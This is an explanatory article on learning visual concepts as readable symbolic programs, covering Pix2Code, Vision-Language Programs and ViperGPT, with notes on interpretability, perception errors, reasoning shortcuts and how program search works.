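# Learning Visual Concepts as Readable Programs, and How Far Reading Them Helps

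## What it means to learn a visual concept as a program

In machine learning, a visual concept is a rule that is true of some images and false of others, such as "all objects are cubes" or "there are three gray objects". A system learns the concept from a few example images and then applies it to new ones. The system is usually a neural network, and the rule it learns is spread across many numerical weights. In a smaller line of research, the system stores the concept as a short symbolic program. A computer runs this program on a new image to decide whether the concept applies, and a person can read the program to see what the rule is.

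Much of the appeal of learning concepts as programs is that people can read them. In *Pix2Code*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2024) argue that, unlike purely neural systems, their system learns concepts that stay interpretable to people, who can also correct them. But "interpretable" covers several claims, and some have much better support than others.

### The task

The learner receives two small sets of images. Every image in the positive set, X⁺, shows the concept, and no image in the negative set, X⁻, does. Nobody tells the learner what the concept is. It has to propose a concept c such that

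- c is true of every image in X⁺, and
- c is false of every image in X⁻.

These labelled pictures are called the support images. A separate batch of test images, not used in the search for the rule, shows whether the rule holds for new images. Most of the Pix2Code experiments use CURI, a benchmark of computer-rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors, two sizes and two materials. It has 14,929 concepts, and each support set contains five positive images and twenty negative ones.

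The test images matter because a learner can separate the support images without learning the concept. The twenty-five support images differ from one another in many ways, and a learner that memorized the five positive ones would sort all twenty-five correctly but fail on new ones.

Some tests of concept learning require only labels for the test images, while others require the rule in words. A program works for both, since a computer can run it to produce the labels and anyone who can read it can learn the rule.

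### Programs, small languages and lambda expressions

Program synthesis is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. Here the specification is the support set, so the program must return true on the positive images and false on the negative ones.

The programs in Pix2Code work on scene descriptions rather than pixels. A neural network, the perception module, turns each image into a scene description, which lists the objects it has detected. Each object becomes a row of eight whole numbers: four for the corners of a box around the object, then one each for size, color, shape and material. Color is in position 5, counting from zero, and a 7 there stands for cyan.

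The search also needs a programming language. A general-purpose language allows far too many programs, most of them useless, so researchers design a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language with only the building blocks that the task seems to need. Besides the whole numbers, the Pix2Code DSL has two dozen of these building blocks, called primitives, including `and`, `not`, `count`, `exists` and `forall`. Each primitive has a type that specifies its inputs and output. For example, `eq?` takes two numbers and returns true or false. The choice of DSL determines which concepts the system can express and which of those have short programs. Program length matters because many systems prefer the shorter of two programs that fit equally well.

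Programs in this DSL are lambda expressions, a notation for writing functions without naming them. The expression `(λ (u) (eq? u 7))` is a function that takes one input, called its argument, and returns true if the argument equals 7. The `u` is a bound variable, a placeholder for the argument that has no meaning outside the expression, so replacing both `u`s with `w` would not change the function. A function's name comes before its arguments, so `(eq? 7 7)` means "7 = 7".

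With that, "all objects are cyan" fits on one line:

```
(λ (x) (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index 5 u) 7)) x))
```

The outer function takes a whole scene, `x`. The primitive `forall` takes a test and a list, applies the test to each item, and returns true only if every item passes. The test here is the inner function. It takes one object, `u`, uses `index` to pick out the number in position 5, and compares that number with 7. Take an invented scene with three objects:

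| Object | Numbers in the scene description | Position 5 | Equal to 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyan metal cube | 20, 44, 61, 85, 1, **7**, 0, 1 | 7 | true |
| Small cyan rubber sphere | 90, 50, 108, 68, 0, **7**, 1, 0 | 7 | true |
| Large gray metal cylinder | 130, 40, 170, 95, 1, **0**, 2, 1 | 0 | false |

One object fails, so `forall` returns false and the scene is not an example of the concept. If the cylinder were cyan, its 0 would be a 7 and the program would return true. The same line works on a scene with ten objects.

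The program Pix2Code actually found for this concept is slightly longer. It takes the 5 and the 7 as arguments instead of fixing them in the test, so the same general function can also be used for "all objects are cubes."

### Where the idea came from

In a 1970 book on pattern recognition, Mikhail Bongard published a hundred puzzles that set the agenda for this research. Each shows twelve simple black-and-white diagrams, six on the left and six on the right, and the solver must say what distinguishes the two sides. In some puzzles the answer is simple, such as triangles on one side and quadrilaterals on the other. In another, the shapes on one side have a horizontal "neck" and those on the other have a vertical one, a feature few solvers will have had reason to notice before.

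Cognitive scientists have instead used programs as a theory of what concepts are in the human mind. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (Parab, 2026) surveys this work. In 2008, Goodman and colleagues treated a concept as a logical rule generated by a probabilistic grammar, and modelled learning as inferring which rule best explains the examples. In 2012, Kemp used a language with "for all" and "there exists", in which the learner looks for the shortest description that fits. Overlan and colleagues used lambda expressions in 2017. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel applied the approach to Bongard's puzzles, using a formal language for visual features. On 35 of the puzzles, the rules their model rated most probable agreed reasonably well with Bongard's own solutions.

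*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) still uses this theory. In it, a language model receives the correct program for a visual puzzle and a participant's answer, then edits a few lines until the program produces something close to that answer. The edited program represents the rule the person may have had in mind.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) applied *DreamCoder*, a general program-learning system, to eight kinds of task, from sorting lists to drawing pictures. DreamCoder writes programs as lambda expressions. It also adds fragments that recur in its solutions to its library, the stock of primitives and learned functions available for later programs. Pix2Code, presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2024, builds directly on this system, adding an object detector that processes images before the program learning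 begins.

According to Wüst and colleagues, nobody had previously used program synthesis to learn complex visual concepts from raw images. That is fair for the DreamCoder line of work but somewhat too broad for the whole field, because *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier Bongard solvers that used formal languages or program synthesis, including one from 2021 that combined program synthesis with logic programming.

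Two later systems use a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, replaced the object detector with a VLM. Langenfeld's group uses a VLM to write the rule as ordinary Python code.

### Why an executed rule is its own explanation

Once Pix2Code has found a program, that program does two jobs: it classifies unseen images, and it serves as the explanation of how they were classified. The argument for the double role is short. Write h for the perception module and P for the program. The label of an image x is then

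P(h(x)).

The perception module turns the image into a scene description, and the program P turns that description into true or false. Nothing else affects the label, so P is a complete and exact account of how the label depends on the scene description, even for images that nobody has tried yet.

Explanations of neural networks mostly lack this property. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes the usual explanation as a second model built to replicate most of what the black box does. Wherever the two models differ, the explanation is wrong about the black box, and a user who sees only the explanation cannot tell where that happens.

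A rule that a network states in words has the same weakness. Suppose a VLM says that the left-hand shapes in a Bongard problem are spirals. Its labels for new images are a separate output, and nothing forces them to follow the stated rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) argues that because language models in general predict likely next words, nothing guarantees a connection between how they explain their behavior and the process that generated it. People are not obviously better. In the earlier human experiment that the paper builds on, participants described their rules much less specifically than their choices implied.

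In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) tested VLMs on the hundred original puzzles in three ways, asking them to state the rule from scratch, to sort each of the twelve images after being told the correct rule, and to brainstorm candidate rules. OpenAI's o1, the best at stating rules, solved 44 puzzles but succeeded at all three tasks on only 14. The stronger models in particular often stated the right rule but missorted images when given that rule. The researchers suggest that the models guess a likely rule from the overall look of the puzzle without executing it on the individual images.

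That may be right, but poor perception would produce much the same results. A model that cannot tell a clockwise spiral from a counterclockwise one will misapply any rule about spirals, however it learned the rule. These models also date from 2024 and are several generations old.

Newer results show a looser version of the same gap. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests rule learning in text games. Across combinations of model and task, it finds a correlation of 0.54 between putting the rule into words and playing efficiently, compared with 0.85 among human players. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) trained a single model both to recognize Bongard-style rules and to write programs that draw new scenes obeying a rule. On combinations of rules held out of training, the model picked the right rule in 66 percent of multiple-choice questions, while its programs scored 38 percent on whether the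 drawn scenes satisfied the rule. These scores measure different things, so the difference between them means little by itself. The design is more informative, because the model receives the target rule as text before it writes a program, so nothing ties the program to the rule the model would have inferred from the pictures.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tests how well a second model predicts a first model's behavior with and without the first model's explanation of itself. For the best-performing models, the explanation corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Stated rules therefore do carry information about behavior, but how much they carry has to be measured for each model, whereas an executed program is linked to the behavior by construction because running it produces that behavior.

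Execution also lets a computer check a rule against the evidence. In one puzzle from the Vision-Language Programs paper, a VLM proposed "contains candle or candles" for a set of pictures of birthday cakes with candles, but the rule is also true of one of the negative images. A search that runs every candidate rule on every support image and ranks them by accuracy automatically gives such a rule a lower score.

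The guarantee has conditions, as the Python-writing solver shows. Langenfeld and colleagues argue that executable programs provide "a verifiable link between reasoning and outcome", but their solver writes several programs for each rule. If at least one program sorts 90 percent or more of the training images correctly, all the programs with the top score vote on each new image, and a reader who wants the exact account must read all of them. If no program reaches the threshold, the VLM labels the image by reasoning in words, so there is no program to read.

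A different limit shows up in Vision-Language Programs. For a puzzle about round objects, the system found

```
(exists_property (get_objects IMG) round)
```

The program's logic is easy to read. It checks whether some object in the image has the property "round". But `get_objects` calls a VLM, and what counts as round depends on that network. In the notation above, the guarantee covers P but not h, which is as opaque as before.

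### What "interpretable" can mean

Faithfulness is how well an account matches the machine it describes. People who call a model interpretable often mean something about the reader instead. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers use the word for several distinct ideas, often without specifying which, and wrote that "any assertion regarding interpretability should fix a specific definition". Two of the definitions in that paper suit programs well.

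One is *simulatability*, which a model has if a person can consider all of it at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The cyan program is easy to simulate on a scene with three objects. Lipton distinguishes the size of a model from the amount of computation in a single prediction. This matters for programs because a `forall` stays the same length however many objects are in the scene, while the number of steps to work through grows with the number of objects.

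So a model's type alone does not make it simulatable. In Lipton's view, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still sorts models by Lipton's definitions, therefore limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

A program can be correct and still be hard to read, although Ellis and colleagues call programs "richly human-interpretable" by design. Their main example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. Written with the library DreamCoder learned, it takes five function calls and reads as "get the nth largest number" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Written with the primitives the system started from, it takes 32 calls, and they describe that version as long and cryptic. Both versions compute the same function, but only the shorter one is useful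 to a reader. The Pix2Code researchers concede something similar about lambda expressions, which they find interpretable but "not very natural to humans". Experiments with people are needed to find out how well they cope with such programs.

The other definition is *decomposability*, which requires each part of the model to have an intuitive explanation on its own. The inputs must be understandable too, so a model with clear steps still fails if it uses features nobody can make sense of. In the cyan program, `forall` and `eq?` meet this requirement. The 5 and the 7 meet it only with a separate table showing that position 5 is color and 7 is cyan. The table gives only the intended meanings of the numbers. Reading the program can't show whether the perception module, a neural network, writes a 7 for cyan objects and no others.

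Lipton also defines *algorithmic transparency*, which concerns the learning procedure. Pix2Code has little of it, since a neural network guides its search. This is acceptable because anyone can check a finished program without knowing how the system found it.

Lipton distinguishes all of these from *post-hoc explanation*, which gives useful information about a model without showing how it works. A typical example is a sentence written by a separate text model, which can be plausible and still misdescribe the decision. An English translation of a program is also a post-hoc explanation if a language model writes it. The program is faithful by construction, but the translation has to be checked separately.

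A program can meet every one of these standards and still express the wrong concept. Given twenty example images for "carrying a surfboard", one version of Vision-Language Programs learned a program that checks only for the action "holding". The program is short, each part makes sense, and it fits 96 percent of the examples, but it never mentions a surfboard. With a hundred examples, the system found a more exact program that did. Someone reading the first program could have spotted the omission at once, but only if they already knew what the images were supposed to have in common.

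## Turning images into symbols that a program can use

A program can test only what the scene description contains. If the description leaves out object sizes, no program can express a rule about size. If it gives a wrong color, the program applies its rule correctly but to false information. The object detector in Pix2Code and the VLM in Vision-Language Programs make different kinds of errors.

### A detector with a fixed set of codes

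Wüst and colleagues built the perception module of Pix2Code from Pix2Seq, a neural network that detects objects by outputting a sequence of numbers. The original Pix2Seq outputs a box and one class label for each object. The Pix2Code version outputs a separate box for each attribute, so a cyan cube gets one box for "cyan", another for "cube", and two more for its size and material. A short routine then groups boxes with nearly identical coordinates and assigns their labels to a single object, which gives the row of eight numbers from the cyan example.

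The researchers fine-tuned the network on 2,000 images from each of two computer-generated sources. The first, CLEVR, is the family of rendered scenes that CURI is based on. The second, Kandinsky Patterns, consists of flat arrangements of triangles, squares and circles, and the researchers also used it to make a second test set, RelKP. This training requires the true attributes of every object in every image. Rendering software can supply them automatically, but for photographs people have to write them down. The vocabulary is also fixed, so the detector has no code for an orange cone and must either miss it or report it as something else.

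On 750 test images from each source, the detector reached an average precision of 89.7 on RelKP and 96.5 on CLEVR. Average precision counts a detection as correct if the label is right and the box overlaps the true box by enough, then combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true objects found. It is therefore not the percentage of objects that the detector gets right. The reported figures average this score over ten overlap thresholds, from 50 to 95 percent, so a detection with the right color but an imprecise box can lower them, even though the imprecision makes no difference to a program about colors. At the 50 percent threshold alone, the scores are 97.8 and 98.8. Neither set of scores measures the share of scenes in which every object and attribute is correct, which matters most here.

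Replacing the detector's scene descriptions with true ones gives an indirect measure of how much detection errors matter. Pix2Code's accuracy then rises from 71.5 to 74.2 percent on CURI and from 90.1 to 91.0 percent on RelKP, so detection errors lower its accuracy only slightly on these simple scenes. The purely neural comparison system improves much more on RelKP, from 59.7 to 91.4 percent, which is slightly above Pix2Code. Most of Pix2Code's lead on that dataset therefore came from its detector, which had learned from labelled attributes to read the images more accurately, and not from the programs.

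Photographs are harder. In a small trial on pictures from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, Pix2Code found no program for two of seven concepts, "there exist two dogs" and "there exists a book or a teddy bear". Wüst and colleagues blame noise from the detector, which the system cannot handle.

### Asking a vision-language model for the words

Vision-Language Programs need no trained detector. A VLM first looks at the images of a task and proposes words for it, typically ten objects, five or ten properties, and up to ten actions. It then goes through the images one at a time and reports which of these words apply. A picture of a birthday cake might become

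```
[[birthday cake], [candles, colorful]]
```

The vocabulary changes with the task, so the same system can handle surfers on a beach and rendered metal cubes.

First, the VLM may never propose the word needed to express the concept. Wüst and colleagues used a language model to judge how often the proposed words covered those in the true rule. Coverage was worst on Bongard-RWR, which recreates Bongard's abstract puzzles with photographs, and the whole system also did worst on that dataset.

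A model may also leave a word on the list unused. On CLEVR-Hans3, where the rules depend on size, the model InternVL3-8B proposed "small" and "large" but often left them out when it described individual objects. It could see size, since performance improved substantially once the researchers added functions for checking directly whether an object was small or large compared with the others.

For about 13 percent of the COCOLogic images, the model Kimi-VL produced a list that the system could not parse, usually because it started repeating items and never closed the list. The system repairs such lists automatically, but the repaired version may contain objects that are not in the picture. The rate of invalid lists varies a great deal between models. InternVL3-14B produced valid lists every time, while 27 percent of Kimi-VL's action lists on Bongard-RWR were invalid.

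One of the prompt's worked examples causes a less visible problem. Its image contains a table and a cup, which are both on the object list, but the answer given as correct is an empty list because neither object has any of the listed properties. A VLM that follows this example will omit a table that has none of those properties, and a program that checks whether a table exists will then return false for a picture of a table. In effect, "table" means "table with at least one of the listed properties", which a reader can't tell from the program. The paper's own birthday cake appears without a property, however, so it is unclear how consistently the models follow the example.

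### How small reading errors add up

Consider a program that checks whether all ten objects in a scene are cyan. Suppose the perception module reads each object correctly 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole description is correct is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

A `forall` rule errs mostly by rejecting scenes it should accept. A single misread object is enough to make the program reject an all-cyan scene, so it wrongly rejects about 18 percent of them. It accepts a scene with nine cyan objects and one gray one only if the module misreads the gray object as cyan. An `exists` rule is prone to the opposite error, because it accepts a scene with no cyan objects if the module misreads any object as cyan. To describe ten-object scenes correctly 98 percent of the time, the module would need to classify about 99.8 percent of individual objects correctly.

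Errors in reading individual objects also compound when searching for a program. A CURI support set has 25 images with two to five objects each, or roughly 90 objects. If the module reads each object correctly 98 percent of the time, it would read all of them correctly only about 16 percent of the time. Many misreadings are irrelevant to the rule, but a single relevant one can make the correct program fail on a support image.

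Wüst and colleagues tested Pix2Code on scenes with up to ten objects, but they used models trained on true scene descriptions to keep image-encoding noise out of the results. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the full system, including the detector, would get such scenes right.

In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) measured the effect by asking a small VLM (7 billion parameters) for the shape and color of every object in an image, then running an exact, hand-written rule on its answers. The rule is true if all objects of the same shape have the same color. The images came from rsbench, a benchmark suite that checks whether a system's symbols mean what they should.

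| Objects in the image | All objects read correctly | Correct label | Correct label despite a misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.5% | 96.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 73.0% | 90.0% | 17.0% |
| 7 | 62.4% | 92.2% | 29.8% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, because an exact rule always gives the correct label when the reading is correct. Reading accuracy fell faster than the simple calculation predicts. If the error rate per object had stayed at its three-object level, about 81 percent of the seven-object images would have been read correctly instead of 62 percent.

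Most of these mistakes don't show up in the labels. With seven objects, the system labeled 92 percent of images correctly, but for nearly a third of those it used a description with at least one mistake. In those cases, anyone who read the rule and the description as an explanation of the label would have been misinformed about the picture. How often a mistake leaves the label correct depends on the rule. When the task was to add two handwritten numbers, the label was correct almost exactly as often as the reading of the digits, because one misread digit nearly always changes the sum.

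The exact rule helped despite these misreadings. When Chen and colleagues trained the same VLM to give the label directly, it scored almost 100 percent on images with three objects, as in its training data, but only 58 percent on images with seven. Perception also improves with better models. With another VLM of similar size, the version with the exact rule labelled 98 percent of the seven-object images correctly.

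### Symbols with the wrong meaning

Random misreadings lower the accuracy under some rules, but a consistent mistake may not lower it at all. Suppose the Pix2Code detector always outputs 6, the code for purple, for cyan objects, and 7, the code for cyan, for purple objects. A program for "all objects have the same color" only checks whether the codes match. Objects still have matching codes exactly when they have the same color, so the program scores 100 percent on any test set. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to assign eight codes to eight colors, and this program gives the same labels under all of them.

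That program never names a color, so the swap does not mislead its reader. "All objects are cyan" is a worse case. The search runs on the detector's output, and in that output every cyan object carries a 6. It would therefore find

```
(λ (x) (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index 5 u) 6)) x))
```

This program also classifies every test image correctly, but a reader who looks up 6 in the table of codes will wrongly conclude that the concept is "all objects are purple".

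Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules call a closely related problem a *reasoning shortcut*. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define it as a situation in which a system predicts labels accurately, and in line with its rules, while attaching its symbols to the wrong things. In the notation used earlier, let s be the true description of a scene and α(s) the description that the perception module gives. A rule P permits a shortcut if

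P(α(s)) = P(s) for every scene in the training data, although α(s) ≠ s for some of them.

Their main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops whenever it should. More data does not help, even if it covers every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the correct and the mistaken network always make the same decision. The mistake matters once the rules change. In an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the same network will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. Even in the car, its explanations are wrong, since it attributes a stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

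Arithmetic gives an even smaller example. If the training data consists of 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network can read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Multiplication would expose the error, because the network would read 4 × 5 as 3 × 6 and get 18 instead of 20. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports experiments in which symbols learned through addition failed in this way when the task changed to multiplication.

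It is hard to tell in advance which tasks are at risk of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the interchangeable colors above. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every task.

Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns networks that must learn their symbols from the final labels alone, under a rule that people have written. Pix2Code instead trains its detector on labelled attributes, then searches for a rule. If the detector swapped cyan and purple on CLEVR images, low average precision would reveal the error. The risk is greater when someone uses the detector on images unlike its training images, or relies on a VLM whose use of words nobody has checked. In either case, good accuracy on the final labels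 is weak evidence that the symbols mean what their names suggest.

### Information leakage

Concept bottleneck models are another attempt to make neural networks readable. A network scores an image on named concepts, such as "red wing" or "long beak", and a simple final layer computes the class from those scores. The prediction is supposed to depend only on the concepts.

*Leakage* occurs when the scores also carry other information. For example, two bird species may both have red wings, but the network may give one a "red wing" score of 0.91 and the other 0.94 because of a difference in the background. The final layer can use that gap to tell the species apart. A person who inspects the prediction sees "red wing" in both cases and cannot tell that the background affected it. If the network and the final layer train together on the class labels, training will reinforce this whenever it improves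 accuracy.

Pix2Code closes most of this channel. A color code is a whole number with eight possible values, so it has no decimals that could carry extra information. The detector also finishes training before the search for a concept begins, so it cannot adapt its codes to the answer. Vision-Language Programs use words, which are similarly coarse, and the prompt for describing an image does not indicate whether the image is a positive example.

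The words a VLM produces can still depend on context. Given an image of a birthday cake, a VLM may report candles because cakes usually have them. A program that tests for "candles" would then partly be testing for birthday cakes, although its text doesn't mention cakes.

### Function calls that answer the whole question

Some systems give the neural network far more to do than naming colors. *ViperGPT* (2023) introduced a system in which a language model writes a Python program to answer a question about an image. The program can call other neural networks as functions. For "How many black cats are in the image?", it might, in simplified form, write

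```
cats = image.find("cat")
black = [c for c in cats if c.verify_property("cat", "black")]
answer = len(black)
```

Here `find` calls an object detector, and `verify_property` calls a network that compares images with text. But the language also includes `simple_query`, which passes a question to BLIP-2, a VLM that can answer questions about images on its own. So the program could equally well be

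```
answer = image.simple_query("How many black cats are there?")
```

The *ViperGPT* paper argues that the intermediate values provide "a fully faithful interpretation of how the model came to its answer", because the answer is built directly from them. Both programs are faithful in this sense, but the second explains nothing because it has no intermediate values worth reading.

In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) examined how much the programs contribute in practice by removing every neural module except BLIP-2. The system kept 95 percent of its average score on questions with free-text answers, and on multiple-choice questions its average rose to 122 percent of the original. They concluded that BLIP-2 accounted for most of the system's performance.

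Their other results complicate that conclusion. Without BLIP-2, the system still kept 84 percent of its free-text score, as judged by a language model, apparently because other modules could do the same work. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, the score fell from 37.2 to 7.7 under the benchmark's own method, which compares the wording of answers. Khandelwal and colleagues prefer the language model's judgments, since matching words would reject "riding a horse" when the expected answer is "horseback riding". Also, a program restricted to BLIP-2 can still ask it several small questions and combine the answers in Python. The experiment shows how heavily the system can depend on one network, but does not measure how often a program passes the whole question to that network.

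*PropTest* (2024) notes that systems of this kind also fall back on a VLM when the generated code crashes. In those cases the answer does not come from a program. Code with correct logic can still give wrong answers if perception is poor. When Chen and colleagues had ViperGPT add two three-digit numbers, its program was logically correct, but it got only 20 percent of the sums right because its detector could not pick out the digits.

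The same distinction applies to learned concepts. One COCOLogic rule is "dog or car, but not both". A program for it uses the VLM only to recognize dogs and cars, and a reader can inspect the logic that connects them. But in the program for round objects, the word "round" is the whole concept, and the code around it adds almost nothing.

### Checking the descriptions

The strongest reply to these objections is that people can read the scene descriptions. Wüst and colleagues point out that when a plain VLM misclassifies an image, the cause stays hidden, whereas Vision-Language Programs let a user trace the error to individual images. A user can read the description of an image the program got wrong and see that the VLM left out the surfboard.

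Researchers have systematically traced errors in other visual programs to their source. *Visual Programming* (2022) manually checked about 100 examples per task and recorded whether each error came from the program or from a module it called. On one set of questions, incorrect programs were the main source of error, affecting 16 percent of examples. On another task, the paper estimated that a better question-answering module could raise performance by up to 24 percent. Total accuracy alone would not have shown which part to fix. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) makes a similar division automatically, labeling the logic of a block of code separately from what its modules recognize.

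An audit of a concept learner can follow the same pattern, for example, using the program for "all objects are cyan" and a new sample of images.

1. **Choose images like those the program will meet.** If it will have to deal with crowded scenes or small objects, the sample needs them too. On RelKP, the Pix2Code detector scored 96.3 on large objects but only 75.4 on small ones.
2. **Write the true description of each image by hand**, without looking at the module's version. Only what the program uses is necessary, which here means the number of objects and their colors.
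3. **Count the images in which the two descriptions agree completely.** Accuracy per object is not enough, for the reasons given above.
4. **Tabulate true colors against reported colors.** This is called a confusion matrix. Scattered errors suggest noise. If 48 of 50 cyan objects appear under purple and 49 of 50 purple ones under cyan, the module has swapped them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) used such tables to expose shortcuts in a network whose symbols obeyed the rules and even contained enough information to reconstruct the input.
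5. **Run the program on both descriptions** and compare the results with the correct label.

The last step separates errors in the program from errors in perception:

| Result on the handwritten description | Result on the module's description | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | No error in the label, though the descriptions may still differ |
| Correct | Wrong | The module misread the image |
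| Wrong | Correct | The program compensates for a misreading |
| Wrong | Wrong | The rule itself is wrong, possibly along with the description |

The third row shows that the colors are swapped. The learned program looks for a 6, but the handwritten description of an all-cyan scene contains only 7s, so the program rejects it. The program gives the correct answer when it uses the module's description. An ordinary accuracy test would never reveal the swap, because it uses only the module's descriptions.

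Sample size limits what an audit can establish. If a module makes no errors on 100 images, its true error rate could still be around 3 percent, since a module with that rate would get all 100 right about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

When the audit finds a problem, one remedy is to train the perception module on labelled objects. Chen and colleagues did this using only images with three objects, but the share of seven-object images that the VLM read without error still rose from 62 to 86 percent. The drawback is that labelling takes work, and according to Marconato and colleagues, preventing reasoning shortcuts without a significant annotation effort is still an open problem.

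Another option, which Wüst and colleagues suggest, is to give Pix2Code's programs probabilities as inputs, although the published system does not do this. If the module assigned each of ten objects a 98 percent probability of being cyan, the program could multiply these figures and report an 82 percent chance that the concept applies, instead of just returning "true". This would help with blurred or half-hidden objects but not with a consistent swap, because the module would assign the 98 percent probability to the wrong color.

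Words such as "round" have no table of codes to check them against, so the practical way to audit them is to collect the objects that the VLM labeled round and those it did not. In the Bongard-RWR puzzle, the positive images show donuts, coins, clocks and wheels, and the negative ones include croissants and notebooks. Eggs, oval mirrors and coins seen from the side would be more informative because people might disagree about them, and the VLM's answers would show where its boundary for "round" lies.

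## Finding a program that separates the images

The search for a program begins once the perception module has described the support images in symbols. Even a small language has far too many programs to try them all. The Pix2Code language has 24 primitives and the numbers 0 to 9, which makes 34 building blocks. The short program for "all objects are cyan" has seven slots to fill (`forall`, `eq?`, `index`, 5, `u`, 7 and `x`). If any building block could go in any slot, there would be 34⁷, or more than 50 billion, ways to fill them. A rule that joins two such conditions with `and` has about twice as many slots.

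Many wrong programs will also fit the support images. A wrong program that agrees with the right one on 90 percent of images has about a 7 percent chance of fitting all 25 support images (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07), so about seventy out of a thousand such programs will fit. The concept a system learns therefore depends on the order in which it tries programs and how it ranks those that fit.

### Pix2Code: a search that learns from its own solutions

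Types rule out many candidates before any program runs. A slot that needs true or false can take `eq?`, but not `length`, which returns a number. Only 13 of the 34 building blocks can fill such a slot.

A neural network called the code model then ranks the remaining candidates. Its input is the labelled scene descriptions and the unfinished program, and its output is a probability for each building block that could come next. For "all objects are cyan", a program might grow like this, with question marks for the empty slots:

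```
(λ (x) ?)
(λ (x) (forall ? x))
(λ (x) (forall (λ (u) (eq? ? ?)) x))
(λ (x) (forall (λ (u) (eq? (index 5 u) 7)) x))
```

At each step, the system extends only the most probable unfinished programs and drops the others, a technique called beam search. This saves much time, but it can drop a program that would have led to the right answer. If the code model gives `count` a low probability early on, the search may never build a program that uses it.

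At first the code model knows nothing, and all the primitives are equally probable. Wüst and colleagues trained the system for 15 rounds on a set of training concepts, with a search limit of 720 seconds and 96 processors. Each round has several phases:

- **Wake.** The system searches for programs that solve the training tasks. Later rounds concentrate on tasks that are still unsolved.
- **Sleep.** The code model trains on the best program found for each task, so that it learns which building blocks suit which images.
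- **Dreaming.** The system generates new programs, along with scene descriptions to match, and trains the code model on these as well. This provides extra practice, which is useful while few real tasks have solutions.
- **Library growth.** The system looks for fragments that recur in its solutions and adds them to the library as new building blocks. It also raises the probability of blocks that it uses often.

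One run on CURI produced this fragment, labelled `f0`:

```
f0 = (λ (x y) (forall (λ (z) (eq? y (index x z)))))
```

`f0` checks whether every object has the value `y` in position `x`. With `f0` in the library, "all objects are cyan" becomes `(f0 5 7)` applied to the scene, which has four slots instead of seven. By the same crude count as before, that leaves about 1.5 million combinations instead of 50 billion. The system then fixed the position in `f0` at 5, for color, to get `f1`, and fixed the color at 6 to get `f8`, which means "all objects are purple".

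Each addition to the library also enlarges the search, because it is one more option to try wherever its type fits. DreamCoder, on which Pix2Code is based, therefore weighs how much the library shortens the programs against the library's size.

### Vision-Language Programs: likely programs first

Vision-Language Programs has no training phase. It works from a probabilistic grammar, a list of rules for building programs in which each rule has a probability. Here are four of the rules:

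```
bool → and(bool, bool)
bool → exists_object(s, object)
s → get_objects(IMG)
object → birthday cake
```

Every program starts as `bool`, a placeholder for a true or false value. The system uses one of the rules to replace each placeholder until none are left. The second, third and fourth rules together give a program that checks whether the image contains a birthday cake. A program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it, so longer programs tend to be less probable.

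Most rules for the same placeholder are equally probable. The exceptions are the rules that insert a word from the VLM's list, such as "birthday cake". Wüst and colleagues weight each word by how well it separates the support images:

weight = (n₊ / N₊) × (n₊ / (n₊ + n₋))

Here N₊ is the number of positive images, n₊ is the number of positive images in which the word occurs, and n₋ is the number of negative images in which it occurs. The first factor is the share of positive images that have the word. The second is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in positive images. Take an invented puzzle with six images on each side:

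| Word | Positive images | Negative images | Weight | Probability after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| table | 6 | 3 | 1 × 6/9 = 0.67 | 44% |
| candles | 5 | 0 | 5/6 × 1 = 0.83 | 55% |
| dog | 0 | 6 | 0.01 | 1% |

"Candles" gets a higher weight than "table" even though it misses one of the positive images, because "table" also occurs in half of the negative ones. The formula would give "dog" a weight of zero, which would prevent the system from using it, so the system substitutes 0.01. Yet "there is no dog" is the only one of these simple rules that sorts all twelve images correctly. Because the weighting favors concepts defined by what is present, the system tries those defined by what is absent late in its search.

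The weighting makes little difference. Compared with equal weights, it changed the average accuracy of the five VLMs tested by between −0.9 and +1.1 percentage points. On CLEVR-Hans3, a set of rendered scenes with compositional rules, the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly, although Wüst and colleagues write that the weighting helps particularly with such rules.

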